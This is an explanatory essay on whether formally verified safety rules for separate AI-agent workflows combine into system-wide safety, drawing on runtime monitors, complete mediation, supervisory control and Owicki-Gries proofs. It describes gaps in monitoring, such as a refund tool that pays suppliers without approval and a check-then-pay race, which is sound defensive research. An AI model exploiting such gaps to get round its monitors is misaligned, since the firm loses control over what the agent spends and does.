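# Does Verified Safety Compose Across an Agent's Workflows?

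## What does verifying a small model of one task prove?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or sending a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. Formal verification means proving mathematically, with software to check the proof, that a system obeys stated rules in every case that a model of the system allows, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tries. Several research groups have begun to apply formal verification to agents, and much of their work covers one job at a time. They write a small model of the job, state its rules and prove that the model obeys them. But an agent that does several jobs moves between them, and the jobs may use the same accounts, files, memory or permissions. Whether the separate proofs together show that the agent is safe depends first on what each proof establishes.

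Suppose a firm gives an agent three workflows, each a bounded task with its own permitted steps, tools and data. Refunds pays customers back, Purchasing pays suppliers, and Reporting reads customer records and summarizes them. The firm may pay out at most 100 a day. It has verified that Refunds pays out at most 60 a day and Purchasing at most 50.

### States, traces and rules

The model behind the Refunds result can be very small. Let r be the amount refunded so far today. The agent may pay a refund of x only if r + x ≤ 60, and r then grows by x. At midnight r resets to 0. The model's state, meaning everything it records about one moment, is the single number r. A small formal model like this, consisting of one workflow's states, the actions allowed in them and the rules they must satisfy, is called a per-task constraint model. The workflow specification is the set of rules that the firm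 verifies the model satisfies, here that r never exceeds 60. The daily limit of 100 is a system-wide rule because it applies to the agent's total effect, and no single workflow specification has to include it.

Suppose the agent pays refunds of 25 and 30 one morning and then proposes one of 10. The state goes from 0 to 25 to 55, and the model rules out the last refund because it would bring the total to 65. The sequence of states and actions in one run is called a trace. Traces can continue indefinitely over many days, so nobody can check all the possible ones individually. The usual solution is to find an invariant, a condition that holds in every reachable state. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* describe proving an invariant by showing that it holds in every starting state and that every transition from a reachable state preserves it. In Refunds, the day starts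 at r = 0, which is below 60. A refund happens only when r + x ≤ 60, and r + x is the new value of r. At midnight, r resets to 0. So r ≤ 60 in every state of every trace, however many refunds the agent proposes and in whatever order.

A limit like this is a safety property as Alpern and Schneider (1985) define the term in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P begins with a finite sequence σᵢ such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β. This means that something bad happens at an identifiable point, here when r reaches 65, and nothing afterwards can undo it.

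A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite stretch α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P, so no finite record can prove a violation. "Every approved refund eventually reaches the customer" is a liveness property because the payment may still come, however long the customer has waited. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

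The distinction between safety and liveness matters for agents because people enforce rules on them with monitors, programs that check each proposed action and block those that break a rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows, as Basin (2012) summarises it, that mechanisms that watch execution can enforce only safety properties. A monitor can act only on what has happened so far, which never shows that a liveness property has been broken. Proving that an agent stays within a limit also doesn't show that the agent is useful, since one that refuses every refund satisfies r ≤ 60. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, a policy language for agents, therefore search separately for forbidden runs and for runs that finish the job.

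### Why model one task and not the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general design for AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They use "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider do, to mean the most important requirements of correct behaviour. Their case for the design rests on the weakness of testing. Users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

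The world model is the hard part. It should cover every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, and overestimate those effects where that is feasible. For a rule such as "never take an action that causes a human harm", somebody has to define harm and causation formally, then model how actions lead to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither term is easy to define in general. For "refund at most 60 a day", the relevant effects are payments, and one number records them. The more effects a rule covers, the larger its model has to be. The main attraction of writing one small model per task is that someone who knows the refund process can read the whole Refunds model and judge whether it is right.

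Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* advised designers to keep protection mechanisms as small and simple as possible. A mistake that opens an unwanted access path does not show up in normal use, so people have to find it by inspecting the mechanism line by line, which works only if the mechanism is small.

The narrow Refunds model bounds how much the agent pays, but it doesn't cover whether the customer deserved the money. It is disputed whether a collection of such models is enough once the workflows interact.

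Britain's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, ARIA, funds a programme called Safeguarded AI that grew out of the same ideas. In its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show frontier AI doing useful work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that the agency was dropping its plan to develop specialised AI systems because frontier models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive anyway.

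The programme's current position dates from its second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). In it, Ammann, who now directs the programme, moves the £18 million once meant for that strand into tooling. Ammann considers international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and has turned the programme towards making society more resilient. One part of the programme builds open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified artefacts. The other applies such methods to real problems, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

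Ammann writes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and that AI tools stand to change that. If they do, saving effort becomes a weaker reason for keeping models small, and readability becomes a stronger one. As machines take over the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people still have to read and audit those. The programme does not take composition for granted, and the goals of its theory strand include a library of results about it.

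### A proof that assumes nothing about the AI

A model of Refunds does not by itself constrain the AI, which can propose a refund of 500 whatever the firm has written down. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) therefore leaves the AI out of its proof and verifies the agent framework, the ordinary program that turns the AI's requests into effects on the outside world.

The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no body. Dafny, the verification language, then has to allow for any return value of the declared type, meaning any action that the framework's interface can express. Specialists call this technique havoc. The same proof therefore covers a careless AI, a hostile one, and a future AI far more capable than either.

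The theorem connects two state machines. An abstract machine contains only the behaviour that the policy is about, and a concrete machine describes how the framework's main loop runs. The policy is a condition on single steps. It relates the state before the step, the action the AI requested, the event that the framework emits at its boundary, and the state afterwards. The theorem has two premises:

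- The abstract machine satisfies the policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions.
- The concrete machine refines the abstract one. The two start in matching states. Whenever the concrete machine takes a step on some action, the abstract machine has a step on the same action, with a matching event, that leaves the two in matching states again. And if the abstract step satisfies its policy, the concrete step satisfies the corresponding concrete policy.

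So every step of every run of the concrete machine satisfies the policy, whatever the AI asks for. The proof uses induction along the concrete run to build an abstract run with the same actions. That abstract run is safe because all abstract runs are, and the safety of each of its steps implies the safety of the matching concrete step.

For Refunds, the policy would allow the framework to emit a payment of x only in a state where r + x ≤ 60. Each time the AI requests 500, the framework rejects the request by emitting an event that has no effect. Moon and Varshney include these rejections among the events so that the theorem covers both what the framework emits and what it records.

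So far this result is only about state machines. Applying it to the running system requires the further assumption that every externally visible effect of the deployed agent corresponds to some event in the model. Every such effect then obeys the policy. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. The older name is complete mediation, the condition that every effect of the agent passes through the monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority", and *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a short guide to their paper, calls this the core of access control today. If the firm's agent can also run scripts, and one of them can reach the bank, money can leave without passing through the monitor even though the proof about Refunds remains correct.

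Complete mediation is easier with a narrow interface. Moon and Varshney warn that a framework which offers the AI a general shell command reduces the guarantee to whatever that command permits. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case with a monitor that runs each shell command in a disposable layer over the file system. The monitor infers from the system calls what the command did, and applies the changes to the real file system only if the policy allows them. On two benchmarks for coding agents, it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Databases and background services are outside that scope because the monitor cannot trace them in detail. It can detect and block all contact with them, but this helps little when a firm's agent needs to work with payment records kept in a database.

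### What remains to be trusted

Moon and Varshney tried their method on PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework, with an interface of four kinds of action. They proved three invariants: every file the framework reads lies under a configured folder, every tool it calls is on an approved list, and the number of steps stays within a bound. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through their test agents. These rules are modest, and none of them would limit how much an agent refunds if a refund tool were on the approved list. The theorem does allow a policy that sets such a limit.

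Even with the proof complete, a user of such a framework has to trust:

- the policy itself, which may not express what the user wants;
- the mappings that pair states and events of the abstract machine with those of the concrete one;
- effect exclusivity;
- the code that turns the AI's raw output into typed actions;
- the Dafny verifier and compiler.

The list does not include the AI, its training or its prompts, which is a real achievement. But the concrete machine is still a model that leaves out concurrent operations, hardware faults and timing, and no proof connects it to the running Python program in those respects.

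One of Moon and Varshney's experiments went wrong in the policy. They had language models write the formal specifications from a template. One test agent read documents from an approved list, but the template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the language model was given the agent's source code, it left the tool-call field empty in every state. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded calls. Dafny accepted the proof and the specification passed all three of Moon and Varshney's quality checks, but nothing constrained which documents the agent read. When the language model was not given the code, it used the tool-call field to represent documents, so the rule did constrain them.

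Related systems also rely on assumptions they do not verify. Shivakumar and colleagues verify the core of a monitor that enforces a contract for one task, such as sending the public fields of a report to Alice at most once. Their original contract for that task did not say where the message must come from, so the monitor would have let unrelated public text go to Alice. Their formal results also assume that the agent makes one call at a time. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) likewise treats the AI as an adversary and assumes that the runtime is correct. Sistla and colleagues prove in the proof assistant Lean that their policies satisfy stated invariants, but they trust the operating system kernel, the tracing of system calls and the software that infers what each command did.

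### Checking a workflow's layout and its contracts

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) verifies the layout of a workflow before it runs. Many agent frameworks represent a workflow as a graph. The nodes are steps, such as a call to a language model, a tool or a human approval, and the edges are the permitted moves between them. Agentproof extracts this graph from the framework and runs six checks on it, such as whether every step has a way forward and whether the graph contains a human approval step. It also tests rules about order, such as "a review must follow a draft email", against every path through the graph. Real runs can only follow those paths, so a clean result holds for every run, provided that the extracted graph is right and does not change during the run.

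Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows with typical mistakes included on purpose, of which 5 had structural defects and 10 had no human approval step. These figures measure whether the tool finds faults, not how common faults are in real use. Some of the checks are weaker than they sound. The basic approval check passes if there is a human step anywhere in the graph, and only an optional variant requires one on every path to a sensitive tool. A workflow breaks the review rule only when a second draft comes before any review, so a single draft that nobody ever reviews does not count. The rule replaces "eventually" with this condition so that a monitor can detect a violation at a finite point. The analysis does not cover what the language model writes in the email.

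*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) attaches a contract to each step, consisting of a precondition the step assumes and a postcondition it guarantees. For every edge from step u to step v, a proof must show that u's postcondition implies v's precondition. The paper's theorem establishes partial correctness: if the workflow's precondition holds at the start and the workflow finishes, its postcondition holds at the end. Whether it finishes needs a separate argument. The theorem covers only workflows without loops or parallel branches, and it assumes that every action the workflow calls meets its own contract. Steps that an outside system, a human or an AI performs remain assumptions, which the runtime records and can check.

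The verified part of GraphFlow is still in development. A year-long pilot at three clinics completed 97.08% of 8,728 runs, but it used an early prototype without verification, so it is evidence for the diagrams and the execution engine but not for the proofs. Nearly all the failures came from outside systems, for example when a clinician lacked permission to place an order in a particular department. Even with verification, GraphFlow's rules would have treated the contracts for those steps as assumptions.

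## Is an agent safe if it obeys every workflow's rules at once?

The firm has verified a limit of 60 on Refunds and a limit of 50 on Purchasing, and one agent moves between the two. The separate proofs make that agent safe only if three conditions hold. Each workflow's guarantee must hold whatever the agent does in the other workflows. The guarantees together must imply the system-wide rules, and here they don't, because the two limits add up to 110 and the daily limit is 100. Finally, the rules together must leave the agent some permitted way to finish its work.

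### When rules combine for free

The guarantees combine with no extra proof when each one holds for every trace of the agent. Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of traces. Let S₁ be the set of traces in which refunds never exceed 60 in a day, and S₂ the set in which purchases never exceed 50. If every trace of the agent lies in both S₁ and S₂, then every trace lies in S₁ ∩ S₂. This is true however the agent switches between workflows, and for any number of rules.

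A firm can use monitors to make an agent obey every workflow's rules at once. Schneider showed that monitors running together enforce the conjunction of their policies. Such monitors can only block actions, and removing some of a system's possible traces never makes it violate a safety property, so adding a Purchasing monitor cannot make the agent break the rules the Refunds monitor enforces. Schneider recommends writing security policies as collections of simple rules because people struggle to understand a single large policy.

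The argument applies only to safety properties. The intersection of two safety properties is always a safety property, but the intersection of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property. For example, "from some point on, the agent only issues refunds" and "from some point on, the agent only makes purchases" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. The argument also doesn't cover confidentiality, because whether a secret leaks depends on the agent's other possible traces as well as the one it follows.

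Firms can easily miss that each rule also has to constrain the agent's whole trace, and that its monitor has to check every action, whichever workflow the agent is in.

### Rules that apply only inside their own workflow

Suppose a firm's Purchasing workflow requires a manager's approval before any payment to a supplier, and the firm has proved that the agent always gets this approval in that workflow. The Refunds workflow has no such rule because it pays customers. If the refund tool accepts any account number, the agent can use it to pay the supplier without approval, and both workflows will still satisfy their specifications.

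The firm wanted the rule "whenever the agent pays a supplier, an approval came first", but proved only "whenever the agent pays a supplier *and is in Purchasing*, an approval came first". The second rule also allows traces in which the agent pays a supplier outside Purchasing without prior approval. The intersection argument still works, but it establishes only the rule the firm proved.

Schneider described the same difficulty with a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works as intended only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending, and some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The firm likewise has to find every tool that can move money to a supplier.

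In *PowerDAG* (2026), a system in which agents analyse electricity distribution grids, a supervisor checks each proposed tool call against a library of rules about which other tools must run first. By design, it lets the call through if the tool has no entry in the library. If a firm added a payment tool to a system like this, agents could make payments without this check until somebody wrote an entry for the tool. The supervisor could refuse unlisted tools instead, but then agents couldn't use any new tool until somebody had written rules for it.

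A rule can also go unenforced within the workflow it was written for. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes compliance as voluntary when the agent itself calls the policy checker, since it may skip the call, and as enforced when the checker has complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through it. Instructions in a prompt are weaker still, because they make a forbidden action less likely but don't block it if the agent proposes it anyway.

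The approval rule can be fixed by attaching it to the payment instead of the workflow. A monitor then checks every payment the agent proposes and, if the payee is a supplier, looks for an approval. This gives the firm the rule it wanted but complicates Refunds. The monitor now needs the supplier list to check a refund, and a supplier who is also a customer has to wait for a manager's approval before getting money back.

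### Monitors that repair or delay actions

Schneider's result about tandem monitors covers only monitors that either allow an action or stop it, and many real monitors do more. In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) studies an agent that orders stock and must pass three gates, which check its authority, its budget and the quality of its data. As long as the gates only approve or reject an action, and any one of them can veto it, the actions that get through are the intersection of the sets each gate allows. The sequence of the gates therefore makes no difference, and adding a gate never lets more actions through.

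This safety can be lost if the firm adds up the gates' scores instead of giving each gate a veto. Suppose three gates each score an action from 0, which means refusal, to 1, and the firm allows any action with a total of at least 2. An action that one gate refuses can then pass if the other two both give it 1. If the firm requires 2.5, no refused action can pass, because the other two gates can add at most 2. For weighted scores, Besanson gives the general condition that a refused action can pass exactly when the threshold is no higher than the largest total the gates can reach with one of them left out.

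Vetoes are not enough if a gate can also repair an action. If the data gate replaces a corrupted unit price with a trusted one, the value of the order changes, and the authority gate may have approved only the old value. Besanson's protocol makes the repairs first and then runs every gate again on the final action. Its soundness proof assumes, among other things, that the number of repairs is bounded and that nothing changes the gates' records between the last check and the action.

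The result of two repairs can also depend on which runs first. Suppose an agent plans to buy 10 units on a budget of 50, and the recorded price is 5 but the true price is 10. If the data gate runs first, it corrects the price, which raises the cost to 100, and the budget gate cuts the purchase to 5 units. If the budget gate runs first, it calculates a cost of 50 and allows all 10 units. The data gate then corrects the price, and the agent spends 100. Besanson ran repairs of this kind in both orders on a grid of 243 cases, and the results differed in 86. The grid is artificial and the study used no language model, so this doesn't show how often real systems would have the problem. But because the order can change the result, a firm should specify it in the policy rather than leave it to whoever writes the code.

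Other monitors hold actions back until the whole sequence satisfies a rule, then release them. Pinisetty, Pradhan, Roop and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited*, examine when several of these monitors can together do the job of one monitor for all the rules. Chaining them, so that one monitor's output becomes the next one's input, does not work in general. For example, one monitor might release actions only in pairs, so that every payment goes out with its ledger entry, while the next releases them only in threes. After four actions, the first monitor passes on all four, but the second releases only three. The third is a payment whose ledger entry is still held back, so the output breaks the first monitor's rule.

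This cannot happen if the first monitor's rule is a safety property, because cutting the end off an acceptable trace then always leaves an acceptable trace. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that the chain enforces both rules in that case. They also prove that a parallel arrangement works for every regular property, meaning any that a finite-state machine can recognise. Both monitors watch the same actions, and the system releases them only when each monitor would let through everything so far. In the example, the system releases nothing until the sixth action. If no sequence satisfied both rules, it would never release anything, so the agent would be safe but unable to do any work.

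### Deadlines, and events that nobody can stop

Rules can also conflict in less obvious ways. Suppose the firm's Refunds workflow must keep every customer invoice for seven years, and its Reporting workflow must erase a customer's data within 30 days of a request. Both are safety properties, since deleting a two-year-old invoice breaks the first and still holding the data on day 31 breaks the second. The firm can easily follow either rule alone. But if a customer asks for erasure and a recent invoice carries their name and address, whatever the firm does next will eventually break one of the rules.

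A monitor can protect the invoice by blocking its deletion, but the agent then breaks the erasure rule on day 31. A monitor that can only stop actions could not enforce the erasure rule even if it were the firm's only rule, because someone has to carry out the deletion. Schneider's example of a rule such monitors cannot enforce is that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This rule is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps. A monitor that could delete records itself could meet the erasure deadline, but only by breaking the invoice rule.

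Control theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s for factories and communication networks. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, survey the theory. A supervisor is a monitor that watches a sequence of events and disables some of those that could come next. It can disable controllable events, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as the machine breaking down. Let L be all the sequences the system can produce, K the sequences its designers want to allow, Σᵤ the uncontrollable events, and pre(K) all the beginnings of sequences in K, including complete ones. K is controllable if

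pre(K)Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ pre(K).

If the system has behaved acceptably so far and something uncontrollable happens, its behaviour must still be acceptable. No supervisor can hold a system to a K that doesn't meet this condition.

The firm can't prevent an erasure request or the arrival of day 31, so both events are uncontrollable. Once the agent has issued an invoice containing personal data, a request can arrive that forces it to break one of the two rules. Ramadge and Wonham show that any set K of allowed behaviors contains a largest controllable part, possibly empty, and that a supervisor which allows exactly this part restricts the system as little as possible. Here, the supervisor would prevent the agent from putting personal data on invoices. If the firm can't do business that way, it has to write an exception into one of the rules, and it can learn this from the analysis before any customer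 makes a request.

### Supervisors that block each other

Separate supervisors can deadlock even when every event is controllable. *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham and Ramadge, 1988) works out when designers can build control piece by piece for legal behaviour that splits into several restrictions. Designers must mark which sequences of events count as completed tasks. A supervisor is nonblocking if the system can still complete a task from every state it can reach.

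Two nonblocking supervisors can block when combined. Suppose Purchasing's supervisor lets the agent pay for an order only after closing it in the records, while Reporting's supervisor lets it close an order only after paying. Under either supervisor alone, the agent can complete both steps. With both in place, it can take neither step, so it is stuck at the start without having broken a rule.

Let K₁ and K₂ be the sets of completed tasks that each supervisor allows. They are nonconflicting if

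pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂),

which means that any beginning common to both sets extends to a completed task common to both. Ramadge and Wonham prove that two nonblocking supervisors are nonblocking together exactly when their sets of completed tasks are nonconflicting. In the example, K₁ contains only "close, pay" and K₂ only "pay, close". The two share the empty beginning, before the agent has done anything, but they have no completed task in common.

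Specifications that contain only safety properties always pass this test. If a safety property allows a trace, it also allows every beginning of that trace, and Ramadge and Wonham note that any two sets of traces with this feature are nonconflicting. The test is trivial in this case because stopping anywhere counts as finishing. A firm that has verified only spending limits therefore has no evidence about deadlock, and to get any it first has to define what counts as a finished refund or purchase.

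Designing for both requirements together avoids the problem. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of one-way doors. The animals must never share a room and must always be able to get back to where they started. The method lists every combination of positions, removes those in which the animals meet, and then removes those from which they can't return. It also has to allow for one door that the supervisor can't close. The resulting supervisor lets either animal leave its starting room, but as soon as one leaves, it shuts the other in.

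### Dead ends that begin before any rule is broken

A version of this problem arises in robotics, where engineers keep a robot or vehicle within a safe region using a control barrier function, a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the region. At each moment the controller may choose only inputs that keep h from falling too fast, typically those with dh/dt ≥ −αh for some constant α > 0. As the system nears the edge of the region, h approaches zero and must fall more slowly. By definition, a single barrier function always leaves at least one allowed input, but there may be no input that satisfies the conditions of two barrier functions at once.

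*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle moving through a wedge-shaped region towards the tip, where two walls meet. It can accelerate by at most 1 unit forwards or backwards and at most 1 unit sideways. If the walls slope at 45 degrees and the vehicle is travelling at speed 1 along the centre line, a quarter of a unit from the tip, it can avoid the upper wall only by braking and accelerating downwards as hard as it can, and the lower wall only by braking and accelerating upwards just as hard. It can do either but not both, and braking in a straight line would take half a unit, twice the distance it has left.

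At that point the vehicle has not broken any rule. A controller that checked each wall separately would not have detected a problem on the way in, just as separate monitors would not detect one when the agent issued the invoice. To prevent this, Breeden and Panagou design each barrier function as though the vehicle had weaker acceleration than it really has. Under certain conditions, the spare acceleration is enough to satisfy all the barriers together. Where it isn't, a second procedure removes the remaining dead ends from the region the vehicle may enter. As a result, the vehicle has to stay out of some states from which it could have escaped.

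Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, write that most results in the field still cover only a single constraint. They use an exact test for whether several constraints are compatible at a given state. Each constraint has the form cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0, where u is the input. Some u satisfies them all exactly when Σλᵢcᵢ ≥ 0 for every choice of non-negative weights λᵢ with Σλᵢdᵢ = 0. For example, the constraints u ≥ 3 and u ≤ 2 can be written as −3 + u ≥ 0 and 2 − u ≥ 0. With both weights equal to 1, the u terms cancel and the constants sum to −1, so the constraints are incompatible.

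Cohen and colleagues prove that upper and lower limits on several quantities are always compatible if the controller can steer each quantity independently. But their result does not account for limits on the input itself, such as the one that traps the vehicle in the wedge. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) accounts for those limits. Its algorithm needs to run only once, before the controller goes into use.

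### What a refused agent does next

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) applies Ramadge and Wonham's theory to language-model agents. It maps each proposed tool call to a step in a Petri net, a diagram that tracks a process's progress. A supervisor admits only calls that are safe and leave the run able to finish (nonblocking). In a factory, a disabled event does not happen, but a language model receives the refusal as an error message and may repeat the call or propose another. The paper therefore looks for supervisors that meet both conditions while hindering the agent as little as possible, measured in refusals or calls to the model. It assumes that every tool call passes through the supervisor (complete mediation) and that the net accurately tracks the running system.

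*MENTOR* (2026) tries to make refusals useful. It works out in advance which calls are unsafe and which make progress on the task. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent advice that names a step the agent must take first or gives corrected arguments. It allows safe calls that make no progress, but sends advice with those too.

Blocking some of an agent's actions doesn't have to make it less successful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that checks before each action raised agents' success on a benchmark that scores the final state of the environment. The blocked actions would have silently corrupted that state and made the task impossible to complete. But blocking only helps when a better action exists. If an agent may not pay for an order before closing it, or close it before paying, no amount of retrying or advice will let it finish the order until somebody changes one of the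 rules.

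## Can one workflow break another's proof through shared state?

The firm's two separate limits together allow more than the daily limit, so it could replace them with one shared budget. Let b be what is left of the day's 100. Each workflow checks that b covers a payment before making it, and each payment reduces b by the amount paid. The daily limit then becomes the system-wide rule b ≥ 0. The firm can prove that Purchasing and Refunds each keep b ≥ 0 when run alone. Together they can still overspend, because one workflow may spend the money between the other's check and its payment.

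Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, gave a method for catching this kind of failure. The firm first proves each workflow correct as if it ran alone, and writes down the conditions the proof relies on between steps. It then proves that no step of one workflow can make a condition in another workflow's proof false. If it succeeds, the proofs are interference-free, and they all hold when the workflows run together, however their steps interleave.

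### Two proofs that are correct separately

The method uses the notation of Tony Hoare's logic for programs, in which {P} S {Q} means that if P is true when program S starts, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. The rule for assignments works backwards. To show that b ≥ 0 holds after b := b − 50, we replace b with b − 50 in the condition and show that b − 50 ≥ 0 held beforehand. So a payment of 50 is safe if b ≥ 50.

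Suppose Purchasing has a supplier's bill of 50 to pay and Refunds owes a customer 60. A proof outline is a program with its conditions written in braces between the steps:

| Purchasing | Refunds |
|---|---|
| {b ≥ 0} | {b ≥ 0} |
| wait until b ≥ 50 | wait until b ≥ 60 |
| {b ≥ 50} | {b ≥ 60} |
| pay: b := b − 50 | pay: b := b − 60 |
| {b ≥ 0} | {b ≥ 0} |

Each column is a correct proof of a workflow running alone. The wait establishes the condition the payment needs, and the payment leaves b at zero or more. The example assumes that each payment updates b in one indivisible step, as a bank's ledger would.

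### The obligation that fails

Let R be a condition in one workflow's outline, let T be a step of another workflow, and let pre(T) be the condition written just before T. The firm has to prove

{R and pre(T)} T {R}

for every such pair. If R is true and T is about to run, R must still be true after T. For Purchasing's condition b ≥ 50 and the payment in Refunds, this proof obligation is

{b ≥ 50 and b ≥ 60} b := b − 60 {b ≥ 50}.

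By the assignment rule, Purchasing's condition b ≥ 50 holds after Refunds pays 60 only if b − 60 ≥ 50 held before the payment, so b must be at least 110. The outlines guarantee only 60, and the firm never has more than 100. Suppose b is 100 and Purchasing checks that b is at least 50. Refunds then checks that b is at least 60 and pays 60, which leaves 40 and makes Purchasing's condition false. Purchasing has already done its check, so it pays 50 and b falls to −10.

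Each outline has three conditions and one payment, so there are six obligations. The second one that fails mirrors the first, with Purchasing's payment making the condition b ≥ 60 false. The other four are about b ≥ 0, and they hold even though b fell below zero in the example. They hold because they assume that each payment's precondition is true when the payment happens. Interference had already made Purchasing's precondition false, so a single failed obligation can invalidate an assumption that the successful ones depend on.

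The failure can happen even when only one program is running at a time. An agent can check the budget for a supplier's bill, pause while a manager approves the bill, issue a refund in the meantime, and then return to pay the supplier. The risk arises whenever an agent can leave a workflow between a check and the action that depends on it.

This gap can be long with language models. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, models agents that read shared data, generate text for seconds or minutes and then write. In one constructed example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. The user then moves the trip to 21 June, but the agent finishes its draft and books the 14th. Khan calls this stale generation. In tests with real language models, it occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads. Khan engineered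 the lowest and highest cases, so the figures show how much the problem depends on the workload but don't measure how common it is. Khan also treats the list of available tools as shared state, since a tool may disappear while an agent is planning to use it.

An obligation can fail even when the program is correct. As Owicki and Gries point out, the proof may have relied on more than it needed. Suppose Reporting copies the budget b into v and prints "at most v is left today". If its proof relies on b = v, any payment breaks that condition. But the report needs only b ≤ v, which payments can't break because they only lower b. The midnight reset can still break it, so Reporting has to finish on the day it started.

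A step therefore interferes only if it breaks a condition, and it may change data another workflow has read without breaking one. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that share state, makes a similar distinction while the agents run. When one agent changes something that another has read, the language model judges whether the change affects the second agent's plan. A new line in a log file usually doesn't, and the agent can carry on without losing any work. With this approach, the firm would depend on the model's judgement instead of the proof that the Owicki-Gries method provides.

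### Making the check and the payment one step

The usual repair is to leave no gap. Owicki and Gries write "await B then S" for a step that waits until B is true and then carries out S before anything else can happen. Purchasing becomes

{b ≥ 0} await b ≥ 50 then b := b − 50 {b ≥ 0}.

The condition b ≥ 50 now matters only inside an indivisible step, where no other workflow can act, so the firm no longer has to prove that other workflows preserve it. With the same change to Refunds, four obligations remain. Each requires that a payment made only when b covers it preserve b ≥ 0, and it does. If Refunds pays first, b is 40, so Purchasing waits until b is at least 50.

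Purchasing may wait for a long time. The firm can use the same outlines to test for deadlock by listing each situation where every unfinished workflow is waiting and showing that the conditions in force there contradict each other. Here, it would have to rule out the situation where Refunds has finished and Purchasing is waiting, so b ≥ 0 and b < 50. Both conditions hold when b = 40, so the test correctly fails to rule out deadlock. In that situation, Purchasing is stuck until the budget resets at midnight.

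The indivisible step also has to be short if a language model is involved. Khan tested a runtime that locks the shared data, which prevented stale generation but multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The firm's budget rule needs much less locking. The model can draft the order with nothing locked, and the payment tool, which is ordinary code, can then check b and pay in one indivisible step. This protects only the budget, so if the order also depends on a price or delivery date that the model read earlier, the tool has to check that too.

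### How the obligations multiply

Suppose a firm has n workflows, each with k conditions and m writes to shared state. Every write has to preserve every condition in the other n − 1 workflows, so the firm has to prove

n(n − 1)km

obligations. The two outlines above, with three conditions and one write each, gave 2 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 6. For 20 workflows with 10 conditions and 5 writes each, the total is 19,000, and a twenty-first workflow of the same size adds another 2,000. The proofs of the individual workflows grow only in proportion to their number.

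Checking the possible orders of events would take far more work, because twenty workflows that make five writes each can interleave them in more than 10¹¹⁶ ways. Each of the 19,000 obligations concerns one step and one condition. Owicki and Gries call the work "quite mechanical". It consists of listing one program's writes and the other's conditions, then checking every pair. Software can prove many such obligations automatically.

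Good design reduces the number of proofs further. In their example of a producer and a consumer that share a buffer, the two proofs have one invariant about the buffer in common, and it is easy to show that each program's steps preserve the other proof's remaining conditions. If all 20 workflows relied on a single shared invariant and otherwise only on private data, the firm would need only one proof per write, showing that the write preserves the invariant. That takes 100 proofs instead of 19,000. After the repair, b ≥ 0 is such an invariant.

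The list of conditions has to include everything the proofs use. Owicki and Gries also gave a rule for proving that parallel programs finish, based on a number that falls on each pass through a loop. The rule required that no other program raise the number, but it didn't require other programs to preserve the conditions used to prove that the number falls. According to *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019), a survey of the field, researchers later found a simple parallel program that satisfies the rule but never finishes.

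### Why the specifications are not enough

When run alone, both versions of Purchasing satisfy the same workflow specification: if b ≥ 0 at the start, then b ≥ 0 at the end. But the version with the gap can overspend when it runs alongside Refunds, and the repaired version can't. Someone who sees only the specification can't tell the two versions apart, because the condition that breaks is in the middle of the proof.

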